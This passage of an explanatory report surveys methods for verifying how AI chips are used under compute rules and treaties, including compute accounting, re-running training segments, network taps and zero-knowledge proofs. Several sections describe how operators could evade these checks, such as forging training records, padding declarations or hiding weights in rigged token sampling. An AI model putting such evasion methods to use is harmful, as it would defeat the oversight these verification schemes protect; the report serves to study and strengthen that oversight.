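Suppose all 12,000 chips in the running example pass attestation, and their replies reach Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds. The verifier then knows that the chips are genuine and haven't gone to China. But the signed replies would be just as valid if the declared 90-day run had lasted 120 days, or if the operator were renting the other 2,000 chips to a Chinese company.

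Fleet Intelligence collects power and activity readings, which indicate how hard the chips are working, but Nvidia's technical post describes signatures only for the measurements of the GPU's configuration. A passed integrity check therefore doesn't make the power and activity readings trustworthy.

Attestation can support a usage figure if the attested software does the metering. For example, a program in a protected environment could count the operations in each job, or the tokens for each customer, and sign the totals. The verifier would review the code, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash in the attestation. If the hashes matched, the verifier could trust the totals as far as it trusted the code and the hardware. The provider would still need to check separately who was behind each customer's account, because the meter wouldn't show this.

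Such a meter also counts only the work that goes through it. An operator could run the metered program for 60 days, restart the chips and run other software for 30 days, and then return to the metered program. Every signed total would still be correct. The program therefore has to record when it was running, using a clock that the operator can't change, so that the verifier can see the gap. For the 10,000 chips in the declared run, a 30-day gap is 7.2 million chip-hours, which at 40 percent utilization is enough for about 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

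## Checking that declared workloads account for all the compute

To enforce a rule against large undeclared training runs, a verifier has to show that no such run took place. A trustworthy meter or an accurate declaration isn't enough on its own, because either may leave out a second run.

The verifier can instead work out how much computing the chips could have delivered in a given period, subtract what the declared workloads used, and check whether the rest would have been enough for a prohibited run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets the verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

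Baker and colleagues call this reconciliation "compute accounting". Heim and colleagues had used the term more narrowly in 2024, for estimating how much compute one customer consumed on one cluster. Avellar and Grunewald use the older sense when they propose that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP to BIS, or to an accredited auditor, twice a year. Such a report can show that a customer stayed within a limit at one provider, but it can't rule out an undeclared run on the provider's other chips.

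### The capacity left over in the running example

The 12,000 chips in the running example supply 25.9 million chip-hours in 90 days. The developer declares a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At an MFU of 40 percent, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 model FLOP per hour, so the declared run accounts for 21.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million chip-hours could supply about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilization, which is less than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

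But the developer's engineers may have achieved higher utilization than that. If they reached 50 percent, the declared run took only 17.3 million chip-hours. Its 10,000 chips would have finished in 72 days and been free for the other 18, while the 2,000 undeclared chips were free throughout. That leaves a total of 8.6 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours the declared run explains | Chip-hours left over | FLOP they could perform |
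|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6 million | 4.3 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 44% | 19.6 million | 6.3 million | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 17.3 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 14.4 million | 11.5 million | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Every row has the same chips, days and declaration, so whether the operator could have hidden a run above 10^25 depends only on the assumed utilization. Hiding one becomes possible just above 44 percent. The developer knows the true utilization, but a developer that reached 50 percent and wanted to hide a run would report 40.

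Even in the 40 percent row, the hidden run stays below the threshold only if it used 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same 4.3 million chip-hours could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would exceed it.

### Three ways to do the accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting. All three use sensors outside the chips and differ mainly in what the verifier has to assume.

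| Option | What needs explaining | What the declared work explains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) | The developer worked about as efficiently as possible, so the verifier sets MFU high |
| B: estimate operations | Hardware operations, estimated on the high side from power and other readings | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) | The chips repeated few calculations, so the verifier sets the ratio low, at 1 in the strictest case |
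| C: match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours with readings that match a checked workload | Hidden work can't produce the same readings |

Option A is the running example's calculation with utilization set to the highest level anyone could plausibly reach. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that level from similar runs or from a theoretical model of the workload. They expect significant uncertainty with either method because utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. They also suggest that the verifier test the chips' peak performance, because a chip maker might collude with a developer from the same country.

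A high assumption can leave honest developers with compute they cannot explain. If a developer really ran at 40 percent and the verifier assumed 50, the developer could not account for 4.3 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such a developer become more efficient, perhaps with financial compensation. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which rival states could be reluctant to agree to.

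Option B avoids guessing the MFU, but the verifier must decide how much recomputation to allow for. Suppose sensors show that the chips performed 4.1 × 10^25 hardware operations, as an honest developer's chips would if they recomputed the forward pass once. If the verifier sets the ratio of HFU to MFU at 1, the declared workload doesn't account for 10^25 of those operations, and the honest developer appears to be hiding compute. A ratio of 1.33 accounts for all of them, but it would also let a developer that stored its intermediate results, and so had nothing to recompute, hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. One solution is to write a maximum ratio into the agreement. Inference doesn't normally involve recomputation, so Option B suits it better than training.

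The verifier would also have to work out the number of operations from the sensors, and power readings constrain that number only loosely because one reading may fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues give a simplified case in which the first server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second server's fit either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. An operator that ran 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second can declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, hiding half of its work. The verifier could reject this declaration because an honest operator would presumably have noticed that swapping the jobs would double its output.

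In Option C, the verifier learns the signature that each declared workload leaves, for example in the chips' power draw, and accepts only the chip-hours that match. This doesn't require a utilization figure. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature the same. They also suggest combining this option with Option A, because a new technique that raised utilization above the assumed level might produce an unexpected signature.

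Kimpson tested a method similar to Option C, which uses recordings from the operator's own chip, and found that leaving out a declared activity can make it fail in two ways. When idle time was missing from all the reference recordings, the monitor sounded the alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so the verifier would soon notice the mistake. In the other test, idle time was missing from the recordings used to define normal activity but present in those used to set the alarm level. This raised the alarm level so much that the monitor gave no false alarms but missed all 188 hidden training episodes. A verifier can catch this fault by running a known training job, since the working monitor flagged every stretch of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17 percent. The same test would not have exposed the contaminated reference recording described earlier, because ordinary training still set off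 the alarm in that case.

### Re-running parts of a declared workload

Accounting is worthless if the declared workloads are fictitious, so the verifier also has to check that they took place. It can do this without repeating the whole run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the other data needed to resume training from that point. The developer also records which training data it used between checkpoints.
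2. It gives the verifier a hash of these records, so that it can't change them later without detection.
3. A random draw then selects some of the segments between checkpoints.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

The two results will rarely be identical. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds them, and different chips use different orders. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the discrepancy relative to how far the segment changed the model:

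Error = distance between the verifier's final weights and the claimed ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the re-run

An honest segment has an error near 0. If the developer skipped the segment and submitted the same checkpoint for its start and end, the error is 1. To set the tolerance, Nguyen and colleagues re-ran segments of their own honest training and multiplied the largest error by ten. For one type of model, an image classifier, the chips' results varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly fabricated run passed because the only suspect segment sampled was 70 percent genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

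*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removes the tolerance by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Anyone can re-run a step of the 1.6-billion-parameter model on a different Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the same bits. On 48 H100s, training was about five times slower than with ordinary software, and MFU fell from 27 percent to 5 percent. This would also make Option A inaccurate, because a verifier that assumed an MFU of 40 percent would accept only an eighth of the chip-hours that such a run took.

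Most experiments with re-running have been small. Nguyen and colleagues used models with at most 500,000 parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test on the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which ten steps were drawn at random after the developer had sealed its records. Seven passed and the checker stopped at the eighth. The test took just over six minutes, including loading the model.

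### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n random ones, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and the verifier is fooled only if all n draws miss. (Drawing without replacement makes the chance of detection slightly higher.)

Suppose the developer in the running example really ran at 40 percent and wants to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. The leftover capacity provides 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer has to free another 2.7 million chip-hours, or 12.5 percent of the declared run, by skipping that part and inventing its records. Checking 23 random segments would have a 95 percent chance of catching this, since 0.875^23 is just under 0.05. The verifier can therefore use the reconciliation to work out the smallest fabrication that would matter, then use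 the formula to calculate how many segments to check.

The formula roughly matched what Nguyen and colleagues measured with ten segments per run. It predicts that at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated would pass, and between 31 and 49 percent did. No runs passed when half of their segments were fabricated.

Re-running 23 segments of a frontier model's training would take a lot of compute. If the developer saved a checkpoint about every two hours, the 90-day run would have 1,000 segments, and re-running 23 of them would take half a million chip-hours, or three weeks on a separate cluster of 1,000 H100s. Checkpoints every 13 minutes would shorten this to about two days, but the developer would have to store 10,000 of them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, so the checkpoints would total 8 petabytes.

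Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the developer submit hashes after each pass through the data, keep the segments drawn from that pass and delete the rest. But they point out that if the verifier announces a fixed number of draws gradually, the developer can see when the last draw has been used and fabricate everything after it. The formula holds only if the developer can't see the draws before committing to the whole run.

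### Forged training records

This kind of check goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had used the compute needed to produce a model, for example in an ownership dispute. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) extended the idea to rules and treaties on large training runs. Chips would store occasional snapshots of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, ask the developer for training records that explained the snapshots, and re-run parts of those records. The detection formula also works for sampling chips. If 2,000 of the 12,000 chips had worked on a hidden run, examining 17 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, provided that the operator couldn't alter the snapshots.

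Re-running segments of a training record is still a good way to check that the record is consistent with itself, but a consistent record doesn't prove that the training took place, as was originally claimed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little compute. This matters for compute accounting because a forgery that took as many chip-hours as honest training would free no capacity for other work.

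Baker and colleagues separate two requirements for the record. It has to be faithful, meaning that the declared work really gives the claimed result, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing that work. Re-running the work addresses faithfulness, but uniqueness needs extra conditions. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, so that it couldn't choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. They also used the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this for the data that the developer declared, the record is suspect. Their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

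Baker and colleagues consider these defenses powerful but say they have had limited experimental testing. A developer also cannot fix the order of the data in advance when the model generates the data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

A developer could also join records from different runs, perhaps including last year's. Almost every segment would then be genuine, so a random sample would probably miss the one at the join. The verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights. To exclude old work, the verifier could send the developer a new random value during the run and require later results to depend on it.

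Nguyen and colleagues tested whether verifiers could spot fabricated training logs by looking for oddities, without re-running the workload. They tried three statistical detectors on fabricated logs that reused genuine measurements. The detectors rated a fabricated log as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Declarations that overstate the work

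A developer that wants to hide compute from this kind of check has a reason to over-report its declared workloads, because each false operation appears to account for chip time that was used elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of the operations in the declared run are padding that the chips never performed. The real run then took 17.3 million chip-hours, and the developer can hide 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining chip-hours.

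Re-running a declared workload may not reveal padding that doesn't affect the result, because the verifier's copy of the program produces the expected checkpoint whether or not the developer's chips did the extra work. Baker and colleagues would look for unused calculations with a compiler and an AI model trained on code, and check whether the developer's model performs as well as its declared compute suggests it should. They think padding is harder to counter than two related tricks. A developer could declare the same job twice, which the verifier can discover by comparing submissions. It could also declare inference with answers that are predictable without running the model, in which case the verifier can demand the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

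Re-running the training can also fail to expose fake code and data. A "training" program could copy finished weights hidden in its data into the model, and it would do so again when the verifier ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run the main training loop itself and accept only certain parts from the developer. One part calculates the model's error on some data. Another updates the weights and has to be short (they mention 10,000 characters). The verifier can replace the part that calculates the direction of the update with a version it knows to be correct, so simply copying in the weights no longer works.

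To check the data, the verifier could test whether words occur with normal frequencies, or ask the developer where a random sample came from. Synthetic data is harder to judge because it can look unusual for legitimate reasons, and the developer may have used a malicious program to generate it. None of these tests is conclusive, and all require access to code and data that developers guard closely.

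### Idle chips and memory exhaustion

The verifier can't confirm that a chip was idle by re-running a workload. If the operator says that its 2,000 undeclared chips were off, the verifier needs other evidence, or it has to count their 4.3 million chip-hours as available for hidden work. Likewise, if the operator says that a network fault idled its 10,000 declared chips for a week, the verifier needs evidence of the fault, or it has to count another 1.7 million chip-hours, enough for 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

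For chips that are supposed to be off for months, cutting the power and checking the meter is probably enough. Memory-exhaustion protocols are an early idea for chips that have to stay on. As in the memory test of Monfared and colleagues, a chip has to answer quickly from random data stored on it, but here the data fills the whole memory, leaving no room for a model. The deadline has to be too short for the chip to fetch the data from the host computer or for another processor to answer in its place.

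If a chip is doing permitted work, the verifier could fill only the remaining memory, and an operator might overstate how much memory the job needs. Theoretical schemes that would prevent this rely on cryptography that is far too slow for AI.

Researchers have also studied how a device can prove that it has wiped its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several methods, at least one of which combines full erasure with a formal proof of security. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping chips every few minutes, or requiring proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95 percent of computation. In the running example, the remaining 5 percent would allow about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

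### Work that isn't AI

AI chips also run weather models, physics simulations and drug searches. Shavit's proposal exempted such work, but an exemption leaves that compute unaccounted for. If the operator said that the 2,000 chips were simulating the climate and the verifier accepted this without checking, the 4.3 million chip-hours would be as open to abuse as before.

A verifier can check many simulations the way it checks training runs, by re-running a segment from an intermediate state. For a search through millions of drug candidates, the verifier can repeat the analysis of a random few. Baker and colleagues also suggest moving non-AI work to other kinds of processor, or showing it to the verifier when it isn't sensitive. An operator with little non-AI work may find it easiest to move it.

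### Data centers outside the account

These checks cover only chips that the verifier knows about. About 3,250 more H100s in another building could perform 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and the declared workloads would still account for all the compute at the first data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which covers how to prove that no undeclared work ran on a known cluster, explicitly excludes such sites.

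A secret site doesn't have to be large enough for the whole project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer could do forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and then use the results in a big training run on its monitored chips. That run could pass every check on its compute, so inspectors would have to review the training code for signs of the forbidden methods.

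Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for hidden data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and the data centers may be hard to detect. Shavit likewise wanted a directory of chip owners to guard against secret stockpiles.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so even data centers with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring. For declared sites, this means the verifier has to add up the leftover capacity of every site that could have taken part in the same run. The 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP left over in the running example is below the European threshold, but two such data centers together would have 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP left over, which is above it.

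## Verifying use when the parties do not trust each other's hardware

Compute accounting requires trust in the equipment and whoever built it. When Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss, they assumed that the operator couldn't forge the readings. Attestation relies on keys that Nvidia puts in its chips. A US regulator checking a US company can probably accept these dependencies, but they are a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China. Neither government has much reason to believe a signed message from a device that the other side designed or could have altered. Even without a rival state involved, Ansari judged in April 2026 that attestation on AI chips needed more research before regulators could rely on it.

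Operators, in turn, distrust the verifier's hardware, because a monitoring device could copy their models and their customers' data.

Taking the devices apart doesn't establish that they can be trusted. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that make its silicon conduct, a change that even an electron microscope would probably miss. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

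*If you can't trust then verify* describes a more encouraging precedent from arms control. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Because the inspectors checked what left each factory, they didn't have to trust anything inside it.

### Checking what leaves the data center

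A 2026 design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, applies a similar idea to data:

1. The operator isolates its computers so that all traffic passes through a device belonging to the verifier, called an interlock.
2. The interlock records hashes of the encrypted traffic, which bind the operator without revealing the data.
3. From time to time, the verifier picks a recorded output at random. The operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.
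4. To keep the model secret, the operator can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can repeat it inside one that the operator controls. A zero-knowledge proof, explained below, would be a third option.

Hidden work is of little use to the operator unless the results get out, and in this design they have to leave disguised as permitted output. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. A cheating operator could rig the draws so that the chosen tokens spell out a secret message. The room for such a message depends on how well the verifier can predict each token:

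Unexplained information (in bits) = −log₂(probability that the repeated computation gives to the observed token)

If a model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and the verifier can't predict its output at all, each token can carry about 17 bits of information. If the verifier repeats the computation and finds that the observed token had a probability of one in four, 2 bits remain. A verifier that also knows the random seed used to pick the token should nearly always get the same token, and at a probability of 93 percent only 0.1 bits remain.

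That last figure is close to the best measurement so far. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this kind of check on a model with 30 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the check limited the capacity for hidden messages to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token.

Suppose the operator in the running example uses all 12,000 chips to serve customers, at 2,000 tokens per second per chip. At 0.1 bits per token, the hidden channel carries:

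12,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2.4 million bits per second

With the check, smuggling out the 800 gigabytes of weights of a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 31 days, compared with a little over four hours without it, at 17 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates a leak of 40 million bits per second even with the check, enough to move a terabyte in under three days. Both calculations assume the worst case, in which every chip is serving customers and the operator controls every output.

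The same bound limits hidden inference. At 2.4 million bits per second, an operator secretly answering questions for a banned customer could send out about 140,000 tokens per second, or 0.6 percent of the declared output. Compressing the text would raise that several times. But a 300-megabyte LoRA adapter, the product of a modest fine-tuning job, could be sent out in 17 minutes, and the answer to a research question might need only a few thousand bits. The bound is therefore much more useful against stolen or secretly trained large models than against hidden research.

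The measurement also depended on the verification server running its code correctly. A company guarding its own weights can set up such a server itself, but two rivals first have to agree on whose server to use.

Most of the remaining 0.1 bits comes from the same rounding differences that complicate re-running training segments. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly if the operator records details such as which requests the chip processed together. If this works for large commercial systems, the room for hidden messages could shrink towards zero without slowing the chips down.

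### A tap that neither side has to trust

The interlock can leak in both directions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes how to build a gateway that avoids this. The gateway uses optical splitters, which are fused glass fibers that split light from one fiber into two. They contain no electronics that could hide a malicious program. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the gateway sent nothing else. Others let the verifier check the operator's equipment in the same way.

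The gateway also has to remove messages hidden outside the text. An operator could encode data in packet header fields that allow arbitrary values, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the numbers alone, each side commits to its own number before both reveal them, and the gateway combines the two. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order, which removes messages hidden in their timing.

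Some hidden channels remain even with the gateway. An operator can fake a hardware failure and use the point at which an answer breaks off as a signal. A cluster of 200,000 chips should have about 96 genuine failures a day, and each could carry up to 13 bits, or roughly a thousand bits a day in total. This is tiny compared with what could be hidden in the tokens themselves. A radio transmitter or a signal on the power line could carry far more and would bypass the gateway, so somebody still has to guard the building. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in.

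Monitoring the traffic that leaves a group of chips is harder for training than for inference. When a data center serves customers, a few hundred chips can form a closed group whose tokens all pass through a tap. In training, thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, so the verifier has to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the network inside it. Cankaya expects that internal traffic to be so heavy that a tap could record only random samples. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests that, because inference naturally splits into separate compartments and frontier training can't, an operator could show that it isn't doing frontier training by proving that its work is compartmentalized, without revealing what the work is.

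### MIRI's system overview

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, combines these parts into a complete system for rival states. Taps record hashes of everything that crosses the boundary, and the operator keeps the underlying data. The verifier can later challenge any hash. As with re-running segments of a training run, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false.

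The operator's data goes to a sealed auditing room inside the data center, so it never leaves the site. The room holds at least three small clusters, including one the operator trusts, one the verifier trusts, and one supplied by a third party. Each cluster repeats the challenged computation, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree. By default, the result lists only the hashes that passed.

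Repeating the work of a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to be sure they can be trusted. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a very simple computer that each party builds for itself. This computer gives the AI chips the inputs, then compares their results with the answer that the operator claimed. The chips never receive that answer, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

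The system is meant to need no new kinds of chip and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The design has not been built, and the working paper lists many open questions, including how to supply power to the auditing room without giving data a way out.

The hardest question may be what to do when a check fails. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the checks won't deter anyone. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. One reader of Cankaya's draft replied that the detector's false-alarm rate limits how well any procedure can work. Another asked whether the system would rule out training across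 several data centers, and suggested it might not if the verifier monitored every site and could match hashes of the data leaving one site with hashes of the data arriving at the next.

### Guarantee processors beside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts the monitor next to the chip instead of at the exit. Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can inspect all the data and instructions that go in and out, and can sign statements about them. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

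Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend placing the guarantee processor in the chip's data path, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the inside of the AI chip. They propose using it to count FLOP in training runs that span many chips.

Such a count has to travel with the data because the work is split across chips. Each guarantee processor could attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result it releases. The receipt would contain a hash of the result and the number of operations used to produce it. The processor could calculate that number from the instructions it observes. For example, multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes about 2 × a × b × c operations.

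Suppose chip A performs 6 trillion operations and sends its result to chips B and C. B performs another 3 trillion, so its receipt shows 9 trillion. C performs another 2 trillion, so its receipt shows 8 trillion. Chip D then combines the two results, which takes 1 trillion operations. If D adds its own operations to the totals on B's and C's receipts, its receipt will show 18 trillion. The true total is 12 trillion, because D has counted chip A's 6 trillion operations twice.

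In a large training run this error would explode. The 10,000 chips in the running example exchange updates about once a second. If each chip added up all the totals it received, every exchange would multiply the count by 10,000. To avoid this, each chip has to report only the operations it has performed since the last exchange, and the group has to add these to one shared total. At 40 percent utilization, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so each exchange adds 4 × 10¹⁸ to the total. After 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days, the receipt on the finished model shows 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, as declared. (Any recomputation would raise the count.)

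Data from outside the system has no receipt. That is fine for ordinary text, but the operator could train a model on unmonitored chips and then load it as a starting point. If the guarantee processors counted zero operations for that earlier training, the finished model might show 5 × 10²⁴ operations when it took 3 × 10²⁵. The processors would have to reject weights without a receipt, or assign them the highest count that the operator could plausibly have reached elsewhere. Synthetic text raises the same problem if the rule counts the compute used to generate it. Because weights can be disguised as training data, the verifier would also have to check some of the files that arrive without receipts.

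The receipts can protect trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues propose letting the devices combine their detailed counts into a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. The same devices could enforce a limit, which a network tap can't do.

The main obstacle is the time needed to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. Even if a manufacturer had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, this would not happen before the end of 2028. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large data centers by 2027, so they also considered adding it to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card. A retrofit is faster, but it may be easier for an attacker to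 separate the monitor from the chip. They guess that an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and up to 20 percent with strong political support.

Researchers disagree about whether rivals could ever trust the same device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that anyone could audit it, and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. Cankaya thinks researchers should give a much lower priority to building processors that two hostile states can both trust, since a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. This seems to me the weakest point of FlexHEG as a tool for treaties.

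Within one country, where the regulator and the developer can accept the same manufacturer, it matters much less.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove to a verifier that it trained a model in a certain way, while keeping the model, data and code secret. The verifier only has to run a short checking program, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's computers.

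Researchers can already prove modest amounts of inference this way. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (2026), from November, describes a proof system for bit-exact inference in which a proof made with the wrong weights fails before the verifier does any computationally intensive work. Training is much harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and every update to the weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the declared run would take all 12,000 chips in the running example about 100,000 years.

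Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, claim that the cost to the developer could fall to between 2 and 10 percent. Their method has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training procedure, its dataset and the model's starting weights. It also states a limit on total FLOP.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the procedure.
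3. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step and publish the hashes. Taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The verifier challenges random steps. The developer runs them again and proves that a random sample of the numbers is correct and matches the published hashes.
5. Each proof updates a running count of FLOP and shows that the total is still within the limit.

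The running count comes from the declared procedure, so the verifier also has to know that the developer didn't do more than it declared. Extra training steps would show up as extra traffic at the taps. Extra layers, or wider ones, wouldn't fit the published hashes. If the developer secretly used α times as much data as it declared, each random check has a chance of 1/α of landing on declared data, so the chance of catching the developer with Q checks is:

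1 − (1/α)^Q

Seven checks would have a 99 percent chance of exposing a doubling of the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the proofs needed for a rule about total compute alone would cost about $15,000 to $25,000.

### Where the saving comes from

Most of the reduction from the earlier estimate comes from checking only a sample of the results. For each large matrix of results, the developer proves that 4,605 random entries are correct. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. Proving every entry would take about 100,000 times as much work. Even with sampling, a proof of one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps therefore includes only ten such proofs, along with thousands of smaller ones. It would cost about 0.3 percent of a $100 million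 training budget.

The developer incurs the other 2 to 10 percent during training, mostly from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only this part of the overhead. On eight H100s training a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was 1.6 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent with texts of 8,192. They then applied these percentages to a model with 405 billion parameters. Models of that size usually split each layer across several chips. Fixing the order of communication between those chips could add another 6 to 10 percent with current software, so the single-digit figure depends on software that nobody has written yet.

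The method is still a proposal, with 13 open problems and an estimated wait of about three years for a usable proof of concept. The riskiest problem is that nobody had shown a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass in the arithmetic that chips use, even for a language model with a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol. The protocol also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training at several sites, which rules out many of the newest models.

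The proofs also have to be combined with taps, because without an outside record of the traffic, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The proofs cover only the declared run, so the verifier still has to account for the capacity that run didn't use.

### Comparing the methods

| | Network taps and re-execution | Guarantee processors | Zero-knowledge proofs of training |
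|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity at the end of 2026 | Designs, simulations and tests of parts | Designs; no working FLOP counter | Proposal; small parts measured |
| Expected cost | Goal of under 10 percent of hardware cost, ideally under 1 percent | Goal of 1 to 2 percent extra | Estimated 2 to 10 percent of training cost, possibly more |
| What the verifier learns | Hashes and a verdict | A signed claim, such as "less than X FLOP" | The proof, the FLOP limit and the model's rough size |
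| Use with existing chips | Yes | Only as a less secure retrofit | Yes, with changes to training software and added taps |
| What the parties must trust | Their own simple computers, optical parts that both can inspect, and guards at the site | One shared device, its factory and its enclosure | The mathematics, the public checking program and the taps |

Taps look like the most realistic choice for an agreement in the next few years, because their parts already exist and neither side has to accept the other's chips. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to record traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 security measures, to make its models harder to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace the auditing room, the part of Cankaya's system that handles the most sensitive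 data. Guarantee processors make more sense where the parties want the hardware to enforce a limit and can wait for new chips.

### Tests in 2026

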